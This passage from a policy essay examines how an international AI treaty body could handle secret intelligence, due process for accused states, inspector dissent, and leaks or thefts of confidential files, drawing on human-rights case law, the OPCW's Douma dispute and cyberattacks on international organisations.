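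The suppliers gave the judges access within about four months of the first halt, so a refusal may not be final. But it is better to settle the terms earlier. Tochilovsky, drawing on the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals, advised prosecutors to plan investigations with their later disclosure duties in mind. An AI treaty body should accept intelligence as evidence only if the supplier agrees beforehand that the cleared sub-panel may read all of it. It could use other intelligence only as leads. If a supplier later withheld material that might help the accused, the committee should drop every allegation that the material could affect.

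This would not help with documents that the supplier never handed over. A government might provide ten intercepted messages that suggest a single large training run and withhold an eleventh in which an engineer mentions "both runs". The treaty could require the supplier to certify that it had searched for contrary evidence, but the sub-panel would have to trust the certificate.

### How much must the accused know?

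After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Britain detained foreign nationals whom it suspected of terrorism but could not deport. A special court could read the secret evidence against them, but the detainees and their own lawyers could not. In *Case of A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights examined what nine of the men had been told.

| What the detainee knew | What stayed secret | Could he answer effectively? |
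|---|---|---|
| Specific purchases, documents and meetings, with names, places and dates (five men) | Further evidence and its sources | Yes |
| Large sums had passed through his account, or he had raised money by fraud (two men) | The evidence linking the money to terrorism | No |
| He allegedly belonged to named extremist groups (two men) | Most of the evidence that the court relied on | No |

The judges gave the example of an allegation that someone had attended a training camp at a stated place between stated dates. An innocent person could offer an alibi without knowing who made the accusation. But the procedure was unfair if the open allegations were only general and the decision depended mainly on closed evidence. British judges adopted the same test later that year. Lord Phillips held, in a passage quoted in The National Archives' *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AS*,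 that a person must know enough about the allegations to give lawyers effective instructions.

An AI treaty body could easily repeat the mistake in the second row. It could give State A the full calculation showing that its chips performed 6 to 9 × 10²⁵ operations in total, which State A does not dispute, but keep secret the reasons for believing that those operations formed a single run. State A needs to know, for example, that the single-run finding relies on a pattern in the network traffic in May, so that its engineers can offer another explanation.

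Even a detailed allegation has to be shown to be true. The UN Security Council's sanctions committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a supporter of terrorism in 2001 at the request of the United States, and the EU froze his assets. After losing in court in 2008, the European Commission sent Kadi the UN's summary of reasons, considered his reply and kept him on its list, although it had no evidence beyond the summary.

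In 2013 the Court of Justice of the European Union found one of the five reasons in that summary too vague. It alleged that Kadi owned Albanian firms that funded extremists, but did not name the firms or the extremists or give a date. The other four were specific enough for Kadi to answer, and he answered them in detail, partly with documents. The Commission could not prove any of them, so the court upheld the earlier ruling against the listing. One proven and sufficiently serious reason would have been enough to keep him on the list.

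The court also ruled that an authority can't cite secrecy to withhold evidence from the judges. *The ECJ's judgment in Kadi II* (European Sanctions, 2013) described this point as "not uncontroversially" decided. If the judges agree that the accused must not see something, they can consider disclosing a summary instead. They must then decide whether the evidence deserves less weight because the accused could not reply to it. In State A's case, the reviewers might lower their estimate from 85% to 70% after considering what State A could have said about the witnesses. The finding would then fail, because the treaty requires 75%.

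These European rules protect people and companies, so State A could not rely on them before a treaty committee, though its companies could rely on them in EU courts. If the treaty body sent the EU only a summary of the evidence and the EU froze a developer's assets, the developer could demand proof in court, and the Commission might again have none to give. Before anyone imposes sanctions, the treaty body should therefore arrange for judges in the countries imposing them to have access to the evidence.

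### Lawyers who cannot consult their clients

Britain used special advocates, who are security-cleared lawyers representing a person's interests in closed hearings, to test the evidence that the detainees could not see. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AHK and Others*, a 2009 case summarised by swarb.co.uk, a senior judge described their work as questioning the evidence, asking for missing documents and arguing that the client should receive a summary. But special advocates can take instructions only before they read the secret material. In the detainees' cases, they could not contact the client after that without the court's permission.

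Critics argue that such an advocate is of limited use, because the advocate usually thinks of the best questions for the client after reading the file. Suppose the file against State A contains a photograph of a network cabinet that supposedly joined all 12,000 chips into one cluster. An engineer who worked there might see at once that the cabinet served only the backup drives, but the advocate would not be allowed to ask the engineer. The European Court of Human Rights accepted much of this criticism, holding that an advocate can't do the job usefully unless the client already knows enough to give effective instructions.

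An AI treaty could improve on the British system by giving the advocate a cleared engineer and a safe way to ask questions. The advocate might ask State A about all ten network cabinets at the site, so that State A could not tell which one was in the photograph. The disputes panel would check the questions for accidental clues. The questions should not go to the government that supplied the photograph, because it would learn the defence's plans, as Clark's would have done. This method works for hardware but less well for an informant, since almost any question about a small meeting would point to the people who attended it.

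A panel that reads all the evidence can't replace an advocate. Before Britain had special advocates, a panel chaired by a senior judge reviewed secret evidence in deportation cases. The European Court of Human Rights found this review inadequate. The person facing deportation had no right to a lawyer before the panel and received only an outline of the case, and the panel's advice was neither binding nor disclosed. The sub-panel proposed for State A would have some of the same weaknesses unless it heard an advocate, gave State A its conclusions and could block a finding that the secret evidence did not support.

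### Checks by people outside the case

Even if State A had a fair chance to reply, other governments might suspect that the treaty body had made a mistake or favoured one side. Several kinds of outside review could help, but each would miss some problems.

| Check | What it could show about State A | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Separate laboratories | Whether a measurement or model test gives the same result twice | Records that someone falsified before the laboratories received them |
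| Cleared panel from rival states | Whether political opponents draw the same conclusion from the full file | Evidence that never entered the file |
| Published methods | Whether the calculation is sound, and which assumptions matter | False measurements |
| Recorded dissent | Which inference is weakest | Errors that every reviewer shares |
| Later release of files | Whether the secret evidence supported the finding | Nothing in time to prevent wrongful sanctions |

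#### Separate laboratories

The OPCW sends samples from serious cases to more than one approved laboratory for analysis, along with control samples whose contents it already knows. An AI treaty body could do the same with dangerous-capability tests. Teams from two or three countries would test State A's model on site, without seeing one another's results. They would also test two disguised reference models, one known to be harmless and one known to have the forbidden ability. The treaty body would disregard the results of any team that got these wrong.

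Suppose each team detects a forbidden ability 90% of the time and wrongly reports one in 5% of harmless models. If three teams work independently and the majority decides, they will detect about 97% of real cases and wrongly flag fewer than 1% of harmless models. But the improvement largely disappears if all three use the same faulty questions, so each team should write some of its own.

#### A panel of rivals

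A review panel could re-examine a finding if new evidence appeared or if a set number of states asked it to. The panel might consist of five cleared experts who had not worked on the case, including people from rival blocs. State A could choose one of them from a standing list of other countries' nationals. State A would then have a reviewer it trusted, without intelligence being shown to its own officials.

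The nationality of the reviewers affects how strongly their agreement supports a finding. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a finding is correct. If a reviewer from the accuser's closest ally would endorse 95% of correct findings and 80% of wrong ones, that reviewer's endorsement raises the observer's estimate only to about 54%. If a reviewer from a friend of State A would endorse 70% of correct findings and 10% of wrong ones, that reviewer's endorsement raises the estimate to about 88%. But the reviewer from State A's friend might also reject a correct finding out of loyalty, so the panel should have to explain its disagreements and not just count votes.

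#### Published methods and recorded dissent

If the treaty body publishes its formula, other governments can apply it to their copy of the chip count. State A's 12,000 chips could have performed about 2.1 × 10²⁶ operations in 200 days at full speed. They would have exceeded 5 × 10²⁵ operations if they averaged more than about 24% of full speed, and the inspectors assumed 30% to 45%. A sceptic can test that assumption by measuring how fast similar chips usually run. The treaty body should still keep its method of choosing inspection sites secret, since a cheat could use it to avoid a visit.

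Dissent is most useful when someone can test it. If State A carried out two runs, as the dissenting reviewer suspects, the network traffic might show a break while engineers loaded a new model. The treaty could let any dissenter send one testable question like this to a separate technical team before the committee voted. If a case depended only on an informant's honesty, there might be nothing to measure, and the dissent would only give readers a reason to be less confident.

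#### Later release

Historians and courts can check old findings only if somebody keeps the files. In the Airbus case, the WTO's procedures required electronic copies of highly sensitive information to be returned or destroyed after the dispute. This protects companies well but makes a full review difficult. An AI treaty body could return such evidence to its owner in a sealed archive, keep a hash of the contents and require the owner to preserve the archive for, say, 15 years. If the owner is the accused, a neutral third party should hold a second copy of everything except model weights and weapon recipes.

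The treaty should also let other international courts ask for the files, and one court's promise of secrecy should not automatically bind another. Serbia gave the Yugoslavia tribunal minutes of its Supreme Defence Council on condition that the sensitive parts stayed confidential. The judges who heard Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia at the International Court of Justice never saw those parts. According to IWPR, a news organisation that covered the trials, the judges never asked the tribunal for the documents. IWPR also reported that some observers speculated the material could have changed the outcome, though nobody can know whether it would have.

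### Does a facilitative process need less disclosure?

A committee that only wants to help a state comply can begin by disclosing much less evidence. It could tell State A that its declared chips don't account for the electricity used in one region and ask for an explanation. State A would not need to see the satellite image that prompted the question, because a mistaken question would only take up some of its time and cause some embarrassment.

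European judges also consider a decision's consequences when determining how much must be disclosed. The European Court of Human Rights required nearly the same safeguards as in a criminal trial because the British detainees faced long and apparently indefinite imprisonment. Kadi's asset freeze was officially described as preventive, but the Court of Justice took into account that it had seriously disrupted his life and damaged his reputation. Disclosure under an AI treaty should likewise reflect how a decision affects a state, whatever the committee calls its procedure.

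| Possible result | Minimum that the accused state should receive |
|---|---|
| Private request for an explanation, or technical help | The subject of the concern and enough detail to investigate it |
| Public finding of non-compliance | The specific allegation, the main reasons, a summary of the closed evidence and an advocate |
| Sanctions, such as losing votes or access to chips | All of this, plus a right to independent review, and no finding based mainly on evidence it had no effective way to answer |

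If the committee announced that it was "assisting" State A with an undeclared data centre, investors and rival governments would treat the announcement as a finding, and the help could become a punishment. The committee should therefore keep the early stage private if it has disclosed only the subject of its concern. It could still publish the number of open cases, so that outsiders would notice if cases stayed open for years.

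A process meant to help a state can also lead to sanctions against it. State A might admit to the committee that one of its companies ignored an order to stop training, then face sanctions for the same run a year later. States that expected this would admit nothing. The treaty could bar the committee from using such an admission as evidence, while allowing inspectors to prove the same facts from meters and logs. Before considering sanctions, the committee would have to send State A a new, detailed statement of the case and give it time to reply, even if the two sides had been discussing the site for months.

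## What happens when secrets leak or are stolen?

A state that explains a violation to a committee in confidence risks a leak. The OPCW has had a procedure for leaks since it opened in 1997. The procedure's hardest public test came after an attack on the Syrian city of Douma.

### The OPCW's breach procedure

The OPCW counts any unauthorised disclosure as a breach of confidentiality, whatever the intention or result. Staff also commit an offence if they break the handling rules in a way that creates a clear risk of disclosure, even if nothing gets out.

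The Director-General must investigate promptly if a state party alleges a breach or the facts support a reasonable belief that somebody has broken the rules. After a preliminary review, the Director-General can close a case that lacks enough evidence. Otherwise, he or she can suspend a suspect or cut off their access to files, and must tell the executive council if the breach affects a state's interests. Investigators then collect documents and interview staff, who have a duty to cooperate. If they need more than three months, the Director-General should send a progress report to those involved, except the suspects.

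The people and states directly involved get the full final report, and any member government can request an edited version. The report includes a rating of how serious the breach was, based on intent, damage and private gain. The next steps depend on who was responsible.

| Who leaked | Possible consequences |
|---|---|
| Serving employee | Discipline under the staff rules, with a right of appeal |
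| Former employee | Written censure, a ban on future employment, or loss of financial entitlements |
| Government or its official | The state must help the investigation and take legal action, and the Director-General may go to the executive council |
| Company or private person | The state with jurisdiction may have to take legal action |

OPCW officials normally have immunity from national courts for their work. The Director-General may waive it after a serious breach, once the investigation has shown who was responsible and that the leak did damage. The Director-General does not have to grant the waiver, but if it is granted, a state should prosecute.

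Under the OPCW's confidentiality annex, the organisation is not liable for breaches by its staff, so a company whose production method reached a competitor could not claim compensation from it. Without this rule, one careless employee could bankrupt a secretariat with a budget of $100 million a year by exposing a secret worth $1 billion. But the rule also means that the people who decide how much to spend on security don't pay for the losses when it fails.

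A state dissatisfied with the Director-General's report can ask the Confidentiality Commission to consider the case. The commission mainly handles breaches involving both a state and the organisation, because the Director-General can't be a neutral judge of those. Five members, one from each region, normally try to mediate. The commission recommended early on that the parties to each case pay its costs, according to an OPCW record of its proceedings.

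The commission heard no cases in its first 19 years (OPCW, 2016). In 2024 Melono described its members as ready to act "if called upon" and mentioned no real dispute. This may be because the OPCW keeps secrets well, or because governments prefer to settle leaks quietly. The commission also cannot hear disputes between the OPCW and its employees, which is what the Douma leaks became.

### The Douma dispute

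More than 40 people died in Douma on 7 April 2018, during an offensive by Bashar al-Assad's government. The United States, Britain and France blamed the deaths on a chemical attack by the government and bombed Syria a week later. Syria and Russia claimed that rebels had staged the scene. The OPCW sent a fact-finding mission to establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons, but not to identify who had used them.

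Brendan Whelan, a chemist on the mission, wrote most of the first draft report. Managers prepared a much shorter version, and Whelan protested that it left out important evidence. The interim report, published that July, stated that laboratories had found chlorinated chemicals but no nerve agent. Whelan left in August. The final report, in March 2019, found reasonable grounds to believe that somebody had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon.

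Two months later, a group that rejected the official account published a study by another OPCW employee, Ian Henderson. He had examined two gas cylinders found in damaged buildings and concluded that they were more likely placed by hand than dropped from the air. In October 2019, Whelan took his own complaints to a sympathetic panel in Brussels under the name "Alex". WikiLeaks then published drafts and internal emails.

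#### What the inspectors alleged

The strongest complaint concerns a meeting with German military toxicologists in June 2018. Maté (2026) reports in *OPCW confirms it buried critical evidence in Syria chemical weapons probe* that the toxicologists thought the victims' rapid collapse and foaming at the mouth did not fit chlorine poisoning. They also raised the possibility of a staged attack. The final report mentions neither the meeting nor their opinion. Maté, a journalist who supports the inspectors, argues that this omission changed the report's conclusion.

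Whelan (2026) adds that the chlorinated chemicals were at levels expected in the natural environment. In a leaked memo, Henderson told the Director-General that about 20 inspectors were concerned, and that only one of the people who wrote the final report had worked on the ground in Douma.

#### How the OPCW replied

The OPCW answered that the mission did most of its analysis in the seven months after Whelan left. The mission had also hired three independent experts in engineering, ballistics and metallurgy, who found through modelling that falling cylinders could have caused the damage. The OPCW considered Henderson's study to be about who was responsible, which lay outside the mission's mandate, so it asked him to pass the study to the team that would investigate responsibility. This last argument is weak because the mission's own experts had studied how the cylinders got there.

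The leaked documents support neither side completely. al-bab's *Leaked OPCW documents*, by a critic of the inspectors, compares the drafts with the published reports. Without annexes, the first draft had 30 pages, the managers' version 16 and the published interim report 11. Much of the missing material reappeared in the final report, which also adopted three of the corrections from a leaked protest email. For example, the final report called the cylinders a "possible" source of the chemical, where the managers had written "likely". One passage disappeared without explanation, but it would have supported the official account, because it described how gas could have spread down a stairwell.

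According to al-bab, "Alex" had also reportedly overstated the findings of the first draft, which listed a non-chemical incident as a possibility but did not conclude that one had happened. The mission appears not to have taken comparison samples elsewhere in Douma, so it is hard to tell whether the traces of chlorinated chemicals were unusual.

#### The breach investigation

In July 2019 Director-General Fernando Arias opened an investigation. His deputy led it, and outside investigators carried it out, interviewing 29 people. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) concluded that Henderson had given university professors a USB drive containing Highly Protected material and misled them into thinking the OPCW had officially engaged them. It also found that he had shown his study to at least seven colleagues who had no need to know what it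 contained, and that Whelan had continued to discuss Highly Protected information with staff after he left.

The investigators found both men guilty of serious breaches but could not establish who had put Henderson's study online, the leak that had prompted the investigation. They noted that both men had refused to cooperate, although Whelan had offered to review the draft report on conditions that the OPCW rejected. AP reported that Arias stood by the mission's conclusions.

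Whelan appealed to the International Labour Organization's tribunal for staff of international bodies. In late 2025 it awarded him €20,000 because the OPCW had denied him due process, according to al-bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal's ruling proves them right* (2026). He had originally sought €350,000. Almassian's *Whistleblower Vindicated* reports that the tribunal set aside the disciplinary decisions and found that the OPCW had not properly informed him of the charges. The tribunal did not rule on what had happened in Douma.

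#### The 2023 attribution report

The OPCW's attribution team, which also investigated the attacks on Ltamenah and Kafr Zeita, had meanwhile found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders (OPCW, 2023). It also found reasonable grounds to believe that chlorine from one of them had killed 43 people, whom the team identified by name. Syria refused to let the team visit the site. The team reviewed more than 19,000 files, 66 witness statements and data from 70 samples, and commissioned cylinder drop trials and models of how the gas would spread. It also investigated suggestions by Syria and other states that the attack was staged, but could not obtain any concrete information to support them.

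This report relied on a different toxicologist, who judged the symptoms broadly consistent with very high concentrations of chlorine. Maté objects that this expert assessed only witnesses' accounts and did not address the German opinion or the foaming visible in videos.

The 2023 report is a better guide to what happened than the leaked documents, because it combines several kinds of evidence that neither inspector had when he objected. But the toxicologists' opinion was relevant, and the OPCW should have published it in 2019 with its reasons for disagreeing. Readers could then have judged the disagreement for themselves, and the leak would have revealed much less.

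### A lawful outlet for dissent

After the breach investigation, the OPCW promised more training, yearly statements from staff about their duties, and a review of its rules, but none of these gives an inspector a better way to object.

Whelan says he wrote to Arias in March and April 2019 and offered to fly to the Netherlands for a meeting. Arias replied in June with a reminder of Whelan's secrecy agreement. When Whelan asked two former colleagues for help that August, the chief of cabinet told them that Arias did not want them to engage with Whelan. The OPCW saw Whelan's efforts as a campaign by somebody who had not seen the later evidence. Both accounts may be accurate, but according to Maté, the OPCW also listed the letters to Arias among Whelan's offences because they contained secret information from the toxicologists. A former inspector apparently could not describe a problem with secret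 evidence even to the head of the organisation without risking punishment.

An AI treaty body should let inspectors file a dissent on any case they worked on, including for two years after leaving. The inspector would write it in the secretariat's secure reading room, so that no secrets were sent by post. A member of the independent disputes panel would read it, check it against the file and reply in writing within 60 days. If the published finding had left out evidence that could change it, the treaty body would have to publish a correction or a short account of the disagreement. Using this channel could never count as a breach.

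The same person could hear complaints that the secretariat was hiding a violation or secretly helping one government. A technician who noticed something like the hidden antennas at the UN Special Commission in Iraq could then report it to that person.

A reporting channel is of little use if people lose their jobs for using it. Staff of international organisations usually can't sue their employer in national courts, so they depend on tribunals like the one that heard Whelan's case, which took about six years to resolve. In February 2025 the same tribunal dismissed a retaliation claim by Francesco Zambon, a former World Health Organization official who had reported misconduct. The Whistleblowing International Network's *Public Statement on ILOAT Judgement in the case of Dr Franscesco Zambon* expressed deep concern about the ruling. An AI treaty could let the panel suspend a dismissal within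 days, until the tribunal decided whether it was retaliation.

Some people would still go to the press, especially if they believed the whole organisation was corrupt. A government could also have a loyal inspector file dissents to delay a finding against it. The treaty should therefore let the committee publish the finding on time and correct it later if the dissent proves right.

### Break-ins at international organisations

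Governments also steal secrets from outside. International organisations make attractive targets because they hold many countries' information and rarely have an intelligence service's defences.

| Date | Target | What happened | Known loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | OPCW | Russian military intelligence officers tried to enter its Wi-Fi network from a car parked next door | None known from this attempt |
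| 2019 | UN offices in Geneva and Vienna | Hackers exploited unpatched software | An estimated 400 gigabytes |
| 2021–22 | International Committee of the Red Cross | Hackers exploited unpatched software and stayed for about 70 days | Exposed data on more than 515,000 vulnerable people |
| 2023 | International Criminal Court | A targeted attack that the court attributed to espionage | Not disclosed |
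| 2025 | International Criminal Court | A second targeted attack, which the court said it had contained | Not disclosed |

Dutch authorities caught the four Russians outside the OPCW and expelled them. According to al-bab, Arias said it was not the first attempt on the organisation. In 2022 the Dutch also turned back a Russian intelligence officer posing as a Brazilian to take up an internship at the International Criminal Court. A treaty body's security thus depends partly on its host country, which would be awkward if some members regarded that country as an adversary.

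A true but incomplete leak can mislead people as badly as a forgery. The day after the car park incident, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, read from a confidential laboratory report on the Salisbury poisoning. He said the laboratory had found traces of BZ, an incapacitating chemical that Western armies had used, and suggested that BZ had poisoned the Skripals. The OPCW had to explain that the BZ came from a control sample, which it had sent to check the laboratory's work. An AI treaty body that mixed disguised reference models into its tests could face the same problem, so it should prepare a short explanation of its controls before testing begins.

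### Iran's complaints about the IAEA

Iran has complained for years that information held by the IAEA reaches its enemies. In 2012, after the assassination of several nuclear scientists, an Iranian diplomat told the UN Security Council that the killers might have used information from the agency's interviews. The agency denied having released the latest victim's name. In June 2025, shortly before Israel attacked Iran, Iranian media published what they described as captured Israeli documents and claimed the documents showed that the agency had passed scientists' names to Israel.

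Nobody outside Iran has publicly confirmed that claim. Israel had its own sources, and in 2018 its agents stole a large part of Iran's nuclear archive. An attack on a scientist or site that the agency knew about therefore does not prove that the agency leaked. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, dismissed the idea that its reporting had caused the war and pointed out that the latest report contained little new information.

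Iran's broader complaint has some basis. The agency sends its quarterly reports on Iran to member governments in confidence, but news organisations often have them within hours. In 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported that Iranian intelligence had itself obtained confidential agency records in the mid-2000s and used them to prepare answers for inspectors. In May 2025 the agency reported that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents.

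After the June 2025 attacks, Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency until somebody could guarantee the safety of its nuclear sites and scientists. Inspectors left within days. In September the two sides agreed on steps to resume inspections, but Iran declared the agreement void in November, after the agency's board demanded more information. The agency lost track of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. The bombing and the wider political conflict caused most of this damage to cooperation. But the allegation of leaks gave Iran a reason many other governments could understand for suspending inspections.

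An agency cannot prove that it has never leaked a secret, but it can make specific accusations easier to check. If a state claimed that inspectors had revealed a scientist's name, the disputes panel could compare the log of everyone who had opened the file with the date of the suspected leak.

### Limiting the damage from a copied AI file

An AI treaty body could keep the rule that it does not pay for its employees' leaks, but it should set up a modest fund for companies that can prove a commercial loss. Compensation would do little to limit the harm if the secret were a dangerous model, because the thief would still have the file. For other secrets, quick action can still reduce the harm.

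#### Early notification

When hackers entered the UN's systems in 2019, the UN did not tell most of the affected staff, who learned about it from journalists the following January. The Red Cross announced its own break-in within about a day of confirming it. The International Criminal Court promised in 2023 to contact people directly if it found that their data had been compromised.

A treaty body should tell an owner within 24 hours of suspecting a theft, even before it knows what the thief took. The OPCW's rules require notice once the Director-General decides to investigate, which may be too late for AI. A laboratory can replace stolen test questions, a data centre can fix the weaknesses in a leaked security plan, and an intelligence service can move an informant. After a theft of model weights, however, the owner can only warn governments, help look for the computers running the model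 and prepare defences against its misuse.

Early warnings will sometimes be false, and a public announcement could tip off an intruder whom investigators are watching. The first notice should therefore go privately to the owner, and a public statement should follow once investigators have shut the intruder out.

#### Compartments

Suppose a treaty body keeps confidential files from 40 developers in one system, which has a 5% chance of a break-in each year. On average it will lose two developers' files a year, but in any given year it will lose either none or all 40. If it divides the files equally among ten separate systems, each with the same 5% risk independent of the others, the average loss is still two. The chance of at least one break-in rises to about 40%, but each break-in exposes only four developers' files, and staff can close the other systems when they detect it. The treaty body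 would have small leaks more often, but a complete loss would be very unlikely.

The systems must be truly separate. Ten databases that share one administrator's password are a single compartment.

Slow connections also limit how much an intruder can steal. An intruder who went unnoticed for 70 days, as happened at the Red Cross, could take about 24 gigabytes over a link limited to 4,000 bytes a second. That is only 2.4% of a one-terabyte model, but it could easily include every training method the treaty body had on file.

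To trace leaks by authorised readers, the secretariat could give each reader a slightly different copy of a document. Two alternative wordings in each of five sentences make 32 versions, enough to identify one reader out of 30 if the leaked text includes all five sentences. This might have helped the Douma investigators, who never found out who passed Henderson's study to the group that published it. The secretariat should vary only the wording, never the figures or conclusions, and keep an unaltered master copy. Readers could still defeat the method by comparing their copies.

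#### Suspending cooperation after a leak

A state whose secrets have leaked will want to stop supplying more. If the treaty gives it no right to stop, it may refuse anyway, but a broad right would let it escape inspection whenever it wished. It could even leak its own files to create an excuse.

After a leak, the treaty should let a state withhold only the kind of information that leaked, and for no more than 30 days unless the disputes panel extends the suspension. If somebody published a site's security plan, the state could withhold other security plans while the secretariat repaired its systems. It would still have to keep its meters running, deposit hashes of its logs and admit inspectors to count chips, so that the inspectors could later check what happened during the suspension.

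The length of a break in inspections matters because a state could cheat during it. In 30 days, the defence ministry in the earlier example could complete about a fifth of a forbidden training run with its 10,000 chips. If a state keeps inspectors out after the panel orders it to readmit them, the committee should record that the state has not demonstrated compliance, even if the original leak was real.
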